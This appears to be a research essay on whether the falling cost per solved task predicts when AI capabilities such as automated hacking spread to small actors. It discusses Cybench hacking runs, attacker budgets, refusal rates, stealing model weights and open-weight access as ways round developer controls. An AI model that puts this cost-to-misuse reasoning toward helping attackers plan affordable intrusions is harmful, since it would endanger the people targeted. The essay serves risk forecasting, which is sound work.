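# Falling Cost per Solved Task as a Leading Indicator of AI Capability Proliferation

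## What cost per solved task measures and what it is meant to predict

Cost per solved task is the money someone has to spend on an AI system, including on failed attempts, to get one correct solution to a given task. Most researchers who publish the figure want to compare models as products, but it may also be useful in AI safety. The price of a solution tends to fall quickly after a system first solves the task. If that fall comes before the capability spreads, tracking prices could help predict when small groups will be able to afford capabilities such as automated hacking.

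A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its headline result is usually the share of tasks a model gets right, regardless of cost. Suppose two AI systems break into the same test network equally often, one at $10,000 per success and the other at $10. They would get the same score despite the difference in cost per solved task, but an intelligence agency could afford either system, while a teenager could afford only the second. The question is whether a fall in cost from $10,000 to $10 predicts when people with as little money as the teenager will start using the capability.

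Pairs like this exist, though with a smaller gap. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models three times each on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% and DeepSeek v4 Flash, from a Chinese company, solved 76.1%. The runs cost $94.58 with Opus and $30.43 with DeepSeek, which had a lower spending cap. Opus is a closed model, which people can use only through an interface its developer controls. DeepSeek, the cheaper of the two, is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training produces), run it and modify it, and nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded.

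### Four prices that are easy to confuse

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and developers charge a listed price per token. In September 2026, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a million output tokens cost $0.50 from Grok-4.1-Fast and $30 from GPT-5.5. Even for a single model, developers charge different rates for text it reads, rereads and writes. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that, for a coding agent at low reasoning effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the spending at one model's list prices.

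Cost per attempt is what one run on a task costs, whether or not it succeeds. It depends on how many tokens the run uses, so it can change a lot even when token prices don't. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), one of OpenAI's Astra models cost a median of 5.3 times as much per task at maximum reasoning effort as at medium effort, but scored no higher. Testers usually limit the cost with a token budget, a cap on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count input, output, and the reasoning a model writes before it answers toward that cap.

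Cost per success is total spending on all attempts divided by the number of successes. The security-testing company Irregular argues for this measure in *When Success Rates Mislead*. On one of its challenges, based on a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 per run. Successful runs cost only $2.87 each, because a run stops when it reaches the goal. But the cost per success was $224, so quoting only the cost of a successful run would understate it by a factor of nearly 80.

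Published figures don't all follow this definition, so they are hard to compare. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) computes cost over completed runs only, even though the median failed run in that study used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. Leaving out failures is reasonable for an engineer comparing tools but wrong for estimating an attacker's budget, which has to cover them. Kassianik and colleagues include failures, but they seem to divide the total cost of three passes through Cybench by the average number of puzzles solved in one pass, which gives $3.18 per solve for Opus and $1.03 for DeepSeek. Dividing by the successes from all three passes lowers these figures to about $1.06 and $0.34, though the ratio between the models stays the same.

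Price at a fixed score is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a chosen benchmark score at a given date. It describes the market, while the other three measures describe a particular model. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that testers can either fix the spending and compare scores or fix the score and compare spending. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) find that the price at a fixed score has been falling by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the best model of the day has risen. They explain that if inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) gets 10 times cheaper, but the next small gain in score needs 100 times as much of it, the new record score costs 10 times as much as the last one.

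Averages over a benchmark also hide the higher cost of hard tasks. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 38 of 75 attempts for $136.15, or $3.58 per success. The larger Opus 5.5 succeeded in 43 of 75 for $353.89, or $8.23 per success. The five additional successes cost an extra $217.74, or about $44 each. Someone who needs one of the hard tasks done should expect to pay closer to $44.

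Cost per solved task does not include the cost of training the model, which the developer pays before anyone can use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a reported cost of up to $100 million for training GPT-4. If the developer sells access to a model or releases its parameters, a small group doesn't have to pay to train it, only to run its own attempts at a task.

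### The formula and a worked example

When attempts are alike, cost per success follows from two numbers:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A costs $80 an attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, while Model B costs $2 an attempt and succeeds 2% of the time. B needs fifty attempts on average to succeed once, so each success costs $100, compared with $267 for A. A's benchmark score would be fifteen times higher, but B is cheaper for someone who needs only one success and can keep trying.

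The $100 is an average, so a buyer can spend that much without getting a solution. Fifty attempts with B cost $100 and give about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^50). To have a 95% chance, the buyer has to plan for 149 attempts with B, which cost $298, or nine with A, which cost $720.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the cost-of-pass for a model m and a problem p as v(m, p) = C(m, p) / R(m, p), where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it produces a correct answer. If R is zero, the cost is infinite. The cost can fall because tokens get cheaper, each attempt uses fewer tokens, or the success rate rises, but a price list shows only the first of these changes.

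They also define a frontier cost-of-pass, which is the lowest cost-of-pass for a problem across all available models, with the wage of a human expert as a further option. The human option is included partly to keep the number finite when no model can solve the problem, but the comparison also matters for misuse. An AI system that hacks for $5,000 changes little if a competent criminal will do the same job for $1,000. The definition assumes that new models join the set and old ones never leave, so the frontier can never rise. This assumption fits open-weight models much better than closed ones, because developers do withdraw closed models and tighten access to them.

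### When the formula gives the wrong answer

Cost per solved task assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If a model fails a task because it lacks some piece of knowledge, the hundredth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. Pooled success rates don't show this. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have solved practically all of the tasks at least once and almost none of them all 20 times. It actually solved 89.35% at least once and 10.93% every time. All 20 attempts failed on roughly a tenth of the tasks, and the average cost per success doesn't show which tasks those are.

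The buyer must also be able to recognise a success. Erol and colleagues illustrate this by instructing a small, cheap model to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best real model, a figure that includes paying a human expert where that is cheaper. The guesser is useless because its owner can't tell right guesses from wrong ones without an answer key. The cost of each attempt should therefore include the cost of checking it. If each check costs $5, the ranking in the invented example reverses, and a success costs $283 with A and $350 with B.

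Knowing whether an answer is correct helps the model as well as its user. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points if the models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points if they didn't. Hacking often provides this feedback, since an intruder usually knows when a login has worked. For tasks where nobody can check the result cheaply, the formula will understate what the capability costs.

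Some tasks may be beyond the model's ability, which would make their cost per solution infinite. Testers see only a run of failures, and what those failures prove depends on how much was spent on them. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to report spending on unsolved tasks, since giving up after $10,000 means something different from giving up after $2. By a standard statistical rule, after n failures and no successes, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the cost per success is at least about a third of the money already spent. With few attempts, a task the model can solve may look impossible. Erol and colleagues ran each model eight times per question, and a model with B's 2% success rate would fail all eight tries 85% of the time. Its cost would then be recorded as infinite when it is really $100.

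The token budget also affects cost per solved task. A cap that is too low cuts off runs that were about to succeed, and one that is too high wastes money on runs that will fail anyway. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Any single figure therefore reflects both the model and the testers' elicitation, meaning their effort to draw out its best performance. Attackers may be better or worse at elicitation than the testers were.

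### Who gains access

Proliferation here means that more actors, particularly smaller and less accountable ones, become able to use a capability. Pilz and colleagues write that an actor can gain a capability by training a model, paying for access through an interface, downloading released parameters, or stealing them. They focus on the time between when a large developer discovers a dangerous capability and when irresponsible actors gain it, because that is the time available to build defences. A useful price signal would indicate how much of that time is left.

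Price is only one of the barriers, and refusals are another. In the Cybench runs, DeepSeek v4 Flash refused no attempts, while Claude Fable 5 refused all 117, which made its cost per success infinite at any token price. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and succeeded in the other 11. Because a refusal costs almost nothing, it had the lowest cost per solve of any model tested. Without the success rate, that figure would make a model that refused about 90% of attempts look like the cheapest one to use for hacking.

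Irregular argues that cost per success suits attackers who have many possible targets, can retry without much consequence and don't care which victim they get. It judges that these attackers can afford $100 or even $1,000 per operation. The measure suits a state agency pursuing one guarded system much less well, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the way in. In its other essay on the subject, *Offense at Scale*, Irregular expects a lower cost per successful break-in to raise the number of attacks. That is plausible for attackers with many possible targets, but it needs evidence.

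### Four tests for a leading indicator

A leading indicator changes a fairly steady interval before the event it is used to predict. Building permits, the textbook example, rise some months before construction does. Cost per solved task must pass four tests to count as a leading indicator.

Cost per solved task is a leading indicator only if it falls before small actors start to use the capability. Checking this requires knowing when the cost fell and when the use began. If criminals adopt a tool while it is still expensive, perhaps by running it on stolen accounts, a later fall in cost comes too late to serve as a warning.

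The indicator's lead time also has to be consistent. If small-time misuse followed three months after one capability fell below $100 per success, but three years after another did, the fall in cost would have come first both times, but the lead time would vary too much for anyone to plan around.

The hardest test may be whether price adds information beyond the benchmark score and the date of the first success. A much simpler rule is to assume that everyone has the capability a year or two after the first success, and price has to predict better than that. Suppose AI systems first solve two tasks on the same day, one at $100 and the other at $10,000, and both prices then fall tenfold a year. The second task reaches $100 two years after the first. The calendar rule gives the same date for both, so if small actors do start using the two capabilities about two years apart, the price was worth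 tracking.

Finally, the indicator has to give few false alarms. Prices fall for nearly everything AI systems can do, including many things no criminal wants, so an alarm set at $100 will go off constantly. The indicator should be judged by how often misuse follows an alarm within a stated time. If it fired for every capability, it would count as predicting every case of misuse but wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to prepare for.

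## Why falling costs should spread a capability: the theory

Most theories of how AI capabilities spread start from the cost of training a model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. This cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, falling by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

### The access effect and the performance effect

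In Pilz and colleagues' model, an investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where compute means computation on specialised chips. Training with that budget produces a model with performance p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). The function f_h improves when chips do more computation per dollar, a figure that has doubled about every two years for machine learning chips. The function f_a improves when researchers find algorithms that need less computation for the same result. Pilz and colleagues call the combined rate at which money is converted into performance "compute efficiency".

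Rising compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that actors with any budget, including the largest, can train a better model for the same money.

Suppose a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a constant budget, and none of them can yet train a model with some capability X. As training becomes more efficient, the large developer can do so first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has moved on to capabilities the other two lack. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first at a few large developers and reach everyone else later, those with larger budgets first.

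This example assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. The largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others and now publish less about their algorithms. Both changes lengthen their lead. But a small actor can rent, download or steal a model it could not have trained itself, which can cut the delay to almost nothing.

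### How much warning this gives

Pilz and colleagues call the time available to build defences the critical period. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect this period to be short. They want developers to use it to test their models and warn governments. They also want defenders to use the strongest models while they still have an advantage, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could also try to lengthen the period by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

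The model predicts the order in which actors gain a capability but not how many months separate them, because its curves are conceptual and have no measured slopes. For some dangers, even a fairly long critical period might not be enough.

The clearest case is a capability that favours attackers so heavily that a better model doesn't help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. Models that nobody can control are another problem, because defenders can't safely use them either. If a careful developer decides not to deploy such a model, someone less careful will still be able to train one later as costs fall.

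The warning can also come late or not at all. Developers may overlook a dangerous capability until the public has the model. Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small laboratory could train a specialised model with that little compute before any large developer has looked at the problem.

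### The argument that cheap models catch up

Using stronger models for defence works only if the leaders stay ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that their advantage will eventually shrink to very little. By "meek" models they mean ones that people train or run on a limited budget. Their argument starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates training compute C to loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

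L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Halving the rest takes about 90 times as much compute, so each 90-fold increase yields half as much improvement as the one before.

The paper compares a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training every year, with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies spending by 3.57 each year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. Their effective compute, which counts the gains from algorithms as extra computation, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the other.

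With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten, the larger developer is spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek one for that 0.09 advantage. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses somewhat different growth rates (1.5 for hardware, 3 for algorithms and 2.5 for investment), but these give a peak at almost the same time. The timing depends more on the scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use an older version and get a peak after about ten years, so the exact timing is open to doubt.

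 The eventual convergence holds under either version.

The gap closes faster for someone who only wants to run a model. If running costs fall ninefold a year, as the paper assumes, a fixed budget runs a model nine times larger each year. A model ten times larger normally takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, so the user's effective training compute grows much faster than model size. The data available in 2025 partly supported this. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best score on a general knowledge benchmark was quickly approaching the best score at any price. With model size as a rough proxy for training budget, however, the gap looked constant or even growing.

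A small gap in loss may still mean a large gap in ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from the original argument, finds that convergence depends on the measure. Any score with an upper limit converges in the long run. A score without one generally converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The success rate on one-hour tasks can't exceed 100%, so cheap models catch up. The length of task that a model can complete half the time has no such limit, so the leaders can stay ahead indefinitely. In chess, for example, a budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, even if the best engines keep improving.

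### Where the two arguments differ

Both arguments imply that any fixed capability will spread, but they differ on whether the leaders' remaining advantage will be worth much. Pilz and colleagues assume that better performance keeps producing useful new capabilities, though they accept that a performance ceiling or quickly diminishing returns would let others catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that loss on a fixed body of human text tracks the abilities people care about. They are unsure whether this holds for models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data, or in contests where a slight edge decides who wins.

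Hacking fits both descriptions. Reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability is a fixed task, and once a cheap model can do it, a better model adds little. But Fogelson and colleagues point out that the number of targets, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders may have no ceiling. Cost per success on a fixed test can track the first kind of capability, but it is a much weaker guide to how an attacker would do against a defender who has a newer model.

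The simple versions of both arguments also assume that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, but there is evidence against this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. An earlier study had estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, but at small scales they could account for less than 100-fold. Much of the difference seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance target for both. If so, large developers would have gained far more than small ones from the same published idea.

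How much this hurts a small actor is unclear. The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, which would cost around $10 at the prices in the *Meek Models* calculation. Someone with $1,000 could afford a much larger run and should get more of the benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that the bias may exist partly because developers kept making their runs larger and so found algorithms suited to large runs. A long-term limit on compute, it suggests, might push them towards algorithms suited to small ones.

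Fogelson and colleagues reply that neither this bias nor secret algorithms would prevent convergence in the long run, as long as some progress reaches everyone. That may be right, but a government preparing for a dangerous capability needs to know whether convergence will take three years or thirty.

### Four ways to get the capability

Which cost has to fall depends on how a small actor gets access to a model. The simplest way is to pay a developer to use its model, in which case the developer's token price has to fall. Cheaper training then helps only if the developer passes on the savings or builds a smaller model that costs less to run.

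A user needs only enough hardware to run an open-weight model, so the cost depends on the price of chips and the amount of computation per attempt. The cost of obtaining a capability can drop suddenly, because once a developer releases the parameters, a model that would have taken millions of dollars to train is available that day for the price of running it.

Training costs matter for actors who train their own models. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that cheaper training could move dangerous models onto small, unmonitored computing clusters, and that controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a cheaper way to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the stronger model's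 capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Anyone distilling a closed model still has to pay for its outputs or get them some other way, so the price of access matters too.

The last route is to steal a model's parameters. The cost of doing so depends on the developer's security rather than on the price of compute. Pilz and colleagues expect theft by competitors, states and major terrorist groups. Afterwards, the thief and anyone they pass the model on to have the same running costs as the user of an open-weight model.

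Training costs still matter to small actors that don't train their own models, because lower costs let more organisations produce models that others might rent, download or steal.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Epoch AI collected estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls, and they range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. The author's own best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

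*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several of the lower figures. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2.7 a year. For image classifiers, it halved every nine months. Counting only gains that don't depend on scale, the improvement is 9% a year. The paper also includes an estimate of a factor of 3.2 for running models, inferred from prices after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

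Estimates from more recent models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale and compared their positions with their training compute. After excluding distilled models, they estimated a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same. They could estimate this for only three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20.

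*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls, based on the models that reached each level with the least compute. The median estimate is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives 60. The author expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. This measure is more relevant to small actors because it tracks how much compute they would need to reproduce an existing result. But the estimates may be too high if developers tune low-compute models to do well on benchmarks.

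These figures measure computation rather than dollars. If hardware also improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, Epoch AI's best guess of 10 means the dollar cost of training falls by a factor of 14 a year.

### Calculating the waiting time

Suppose a success costs C dollars today, an actor can spend B dollars, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is C / r^t. The actor can afford a success when this equals B, so r^t = C/B, and taking logarithms gives

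t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

For a capability that costs $10,000 today, the waiting times are:

| Yearly factor of decline | Budget of $1,000 | Budget of $100 | Budget of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 31 | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |

The rates from 3 to 31 come from price records on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. Because the formula uses logarithms, a large error in the estimated budget changes the wait only moderately. If the actor has $10 rather than $100, the wait is one year longer when costs fall tenfold a year and about two years longer when they fall threefold. Uncertainty about the rate matters more. With Epoch AI's interval for training compute, from 2 to 50, a hundredfold fall could take anywhere from 1.2 to 6.6 years.

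By the same formula, how long a capability takes to become affordable depends on whether someone has to train a model or only run one. If costs fall by a factor of 3.9 a year, the rate in *Meek Models*, the $100 million reported for training GPT-4 would take 8.4 years to fall to $1,000. At a factor of 14 a year, it would still take 4.4 years. Running a model usually costs far less to begin with.

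In the simplest version of the Pilz model, a large developer reaches each capability as soon as the training cost falls to its budget. By the formula, a smaller actor follows after a delay that depends only on the ratio of their budgets and on r. If r is the same for every capability, so is the delay. The calendar rule, which assumes a fixed delay after the first success, would then predict a capability's spread as well as price does.

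The formula predicts actual use only if money is what is stopping the actor. A group that could already afford $10,000 and hasn't attacked anyone may not start when the price reaches $100, since it may lack skill, targets or motive. The actor must also be able to use the model at that price. If the only capable model refuses to help, the cost may stay above the actor's budget for years, then suddenly fall below it when another model becomes available.

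Finally, the decline has to be reasonably smooth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues find that progress in training algorithms came mostly from a few large changes, with small refinements in between. If costs fell a hundredfold in a single step every two years, the average would still be a factor of 10 a year, and the formula would give two years for a fall from $10,000 to $100. But the actual wait could be anything from a few days to two years, depending on when the next step came.

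## Price records on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks

Reasoning and mathematics benchmarks have the longest price histories, so they show how fast and how smoothly prices have fallen. To build a price record, researchers collect dated prices and scores for many models. Among the models at or above a chosen score, they keep each one that was cheaper than every earlier one, then fit an exponential curve to their prices. The curve gives the factor by which the price at that score falls each year.

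In 2025, Epoch AI compiled price records for six benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and chatbot quality. One tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Prices are per million tokens, at a ratio of three input tokens to one output token.

| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
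| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted curve falls by a factor of 40 a year, but prices moved in jumps. They fell 46-fold between late February and early May 2024, then only 8% in the next seven months, when they would have fallen ninefold at the curve's rate. Phi 4 did score much higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash, so buyers were still getting more for their money. GPT-4's level is also a low bar, since guessing among four answers gets 25%. Claude 3 Haiku just qualified with exactly 33%, but two sets of tests of the same models on this benchmark differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points.

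Across all six benchmarks, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. When Epoch AI removed data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200. It warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

The figure of 900 seems to come from GPT-4o's level of performance on GPQA Diamond, where the record consists of four prices over seven months. The last price is for Phi 4, a small Microsoft model. Refitting the curve without Phi 4, but with the two cheaper models that followed over the next two months, gives a factor of about 150. That is still very fast, but Phi 4 alone had raised the estimate sixfold.

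### The price of running a whole benchmark

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they generate so many tokens before answering that the price per token understates their cost. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, instead calculates the cost of running each full benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest price available at the time. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models.

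When a model's price changed, they added a new data point, which gave them 138 points from 93 models for GPQA Diamond. They also covered a mock version of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and a coding benchmark with far less data. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

where logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 60%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price for models with the same score. If it is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

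The main estimates use only models on the price-performance frontier, excluding any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. On GPQA Diamond, the price at a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On AIME, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. The headline figure of five to ten is based on these estimates. With all models included, the factors were lower, at 3.8 for GPQA Diamond and 7.0 for AIME.

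The frontier is the better sample for predicting misuse, because a new model that is both worse and more expensive than an old one does not make any task more affordable, and nobody short of money would choose it.

The rate of price decline also depended on the score. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by their GPQA Diamond scores and tracked the lowest price in each. That price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take 1.3 years in the highest band and 8.7 years in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have gained more from distillation and from "mixture of experts" designs, which run only part of the network for each token.

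These differences could make price a better predictor than the calendar rule, which assumes the same delay for every capability. But they also make the forecast harder, because a new capability has only a few prices of its own, and nobody knows yet whether it will be more like the top band or the bottom one.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the causes of the fall. They treated the price of open-weight models as close to the cost of running them, because any company can offer the same model and undercut a rival that charges too much. Dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year, leaves a factor of about three. They attribute this to better algorithms, a category that also includes better training data and distillation. They measure the effect of competition by comparing closed models with open-weight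 ones. Dividing their published rate for all models by the rate for open-weight models gives roughly the same thing:

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all frontier models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Share due to hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Share due to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Remainder, attributed to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |

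The last three factors multiply to give the first row. The estimates for algorithms are almost the same on both benchmarks, which is reassuring, but the estimates for competition differ more. Competition is estimated as the remainder, so it may also include gains from better algorithms that closed developers kept secret. Such algorithms would make their prices fall faster than open-weight prices, and this method would count the difference as competition.

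The factor of three also depends on using only frontier models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, less than hardware improvements alone would explain.

In an earlier forum post based on a different benchmark, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found factors from 3 to 12 for open-weight models, depending on the method. They also found that input tokens were getting cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens. An average price that counts three input tokens for every output token would therefore overstate the savings on tasks with long outputs.

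### How much progress came from spending more

The same data can show how scores rise when spending stays fixed. On GPQA Diamond, frontier models improved by 1.30 logit units a year, enough to take a model from 50% to 79%. When Gundlach and colleagues controlled for the cost of running the benchmark, the improvement was 0.68 units a year, or from 50% to 66%. About half of the progress on this benchmark was therefore associated with higher spending. Among models below a fixed price, scores had levelled off.

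This result is less solid than it looks. Among the seven models that had set a new record score, progress was 1.00 units a year with or without the control for cost. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of spending if spending rose over time, so this check neither refutes nor supports the finding.

On AIME, controlling for cost made much less difference. A model costing $0.10 to run matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding gained more from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. If hacking skill also comes mostly from this kind of training, it may become available on small budgets sooner than the GPQA Diamond results suggest.

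### Why the estimates disagree

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall by a factor of five to ten a year, and they give three reasons why this is so far below Epoch AI's median of 50. One is that they count all the tokens a model uses, which matters most for reasoning models because these can be cheap per token but expensive per question. Epoch AI had checked whether the total cost of running a benchmark fell as fast as the price per token, and found fairly similar rates. The largest gap was a factor of 200 a year against 400. However, the data for that check included no reasoning models, so it can't show whether the rates are also similar for them.

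Another reason is that their data start in April 2024, so they miss the first year or so after GPT-4's release, when they think prices may have fallen unusually fast. But Epoch AI's rates went up when it removed the data from before 2024, which fits badly with this explanation. Both studies could still be right if prices fell more slowly after February 2025, when Epoch AI's price data end. In their earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues noticed signs of a slowdown by mid-2025.

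Third, they have almost ten times as many models for each benchmark. This is probably the most convincing of the three reasons, given how much a single model changed Epoch AI's highest estimate.

Erol and colleagues measured the cost-of-pass directly and found that it fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2 a year on another, a set of AIME problems. Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of 11.7 a year on a mock AIME, so the rate is uncertain even for a single type of task.

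Gundlach and colleagues revised their study in March 2026, but their price data still end in November 2025. In October 2026, Tadepalli used their open-weight estimate for GPQA Diamond as his main measure of how fast models become cheaper to run, leaving hardware aside. Because that estimate rests on few models and a short period, he combined it with three estimates from training, which lowered the factor from 3.2 to 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. For forecasting what small actors can afford, a factor of five to ten a year is more useful because it includes savings from hardware and competition. But the fall could easily be twice as fast or half as fast for any given task.

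### The ARC-AGI record

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that are easy for most people but were long very hard for AI systems. In the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, publishes the cost per task next to the score, so the series can serve as a worked example.

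In December 2024, an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI with six attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists the cost of these runs as $26 and $4,560 per task. People had solved the same kind of task for about $5 each.

OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from another model's price. It used o1-pro's price in March 2025, then switched to o3-pro's much lower price in December 2025. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), written before the switch, gives $200 a task for the smaller run. At o1-pro's price of $600 per million tokens, the larger run would have cost about $34,000 a task, while Gundlach and colleagues put the cost of the same run at about $3,000 a task.

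A year later, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a task. In a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, it called this an efficiency improvement of about 390-fold in one year. This is far more than a factor of five to ten, but much of the difference comes from starting with the larger o3 run, which used 172 times as much computation as the smaller one to gain 12 percentage points. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 a task, which is about 50 times cheaper than the smaller run if that run cost $26 a task, or 400 times cheaper if it cost $200.

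The first price of a new capability is a poor basis for a trend because the first team to succeed may have spent far more than it needed to, and there may be no market price for the model it used. On ARC-AGI-1, the price clearly fell fast, but the rate is uncertain by almost a factor of ten.

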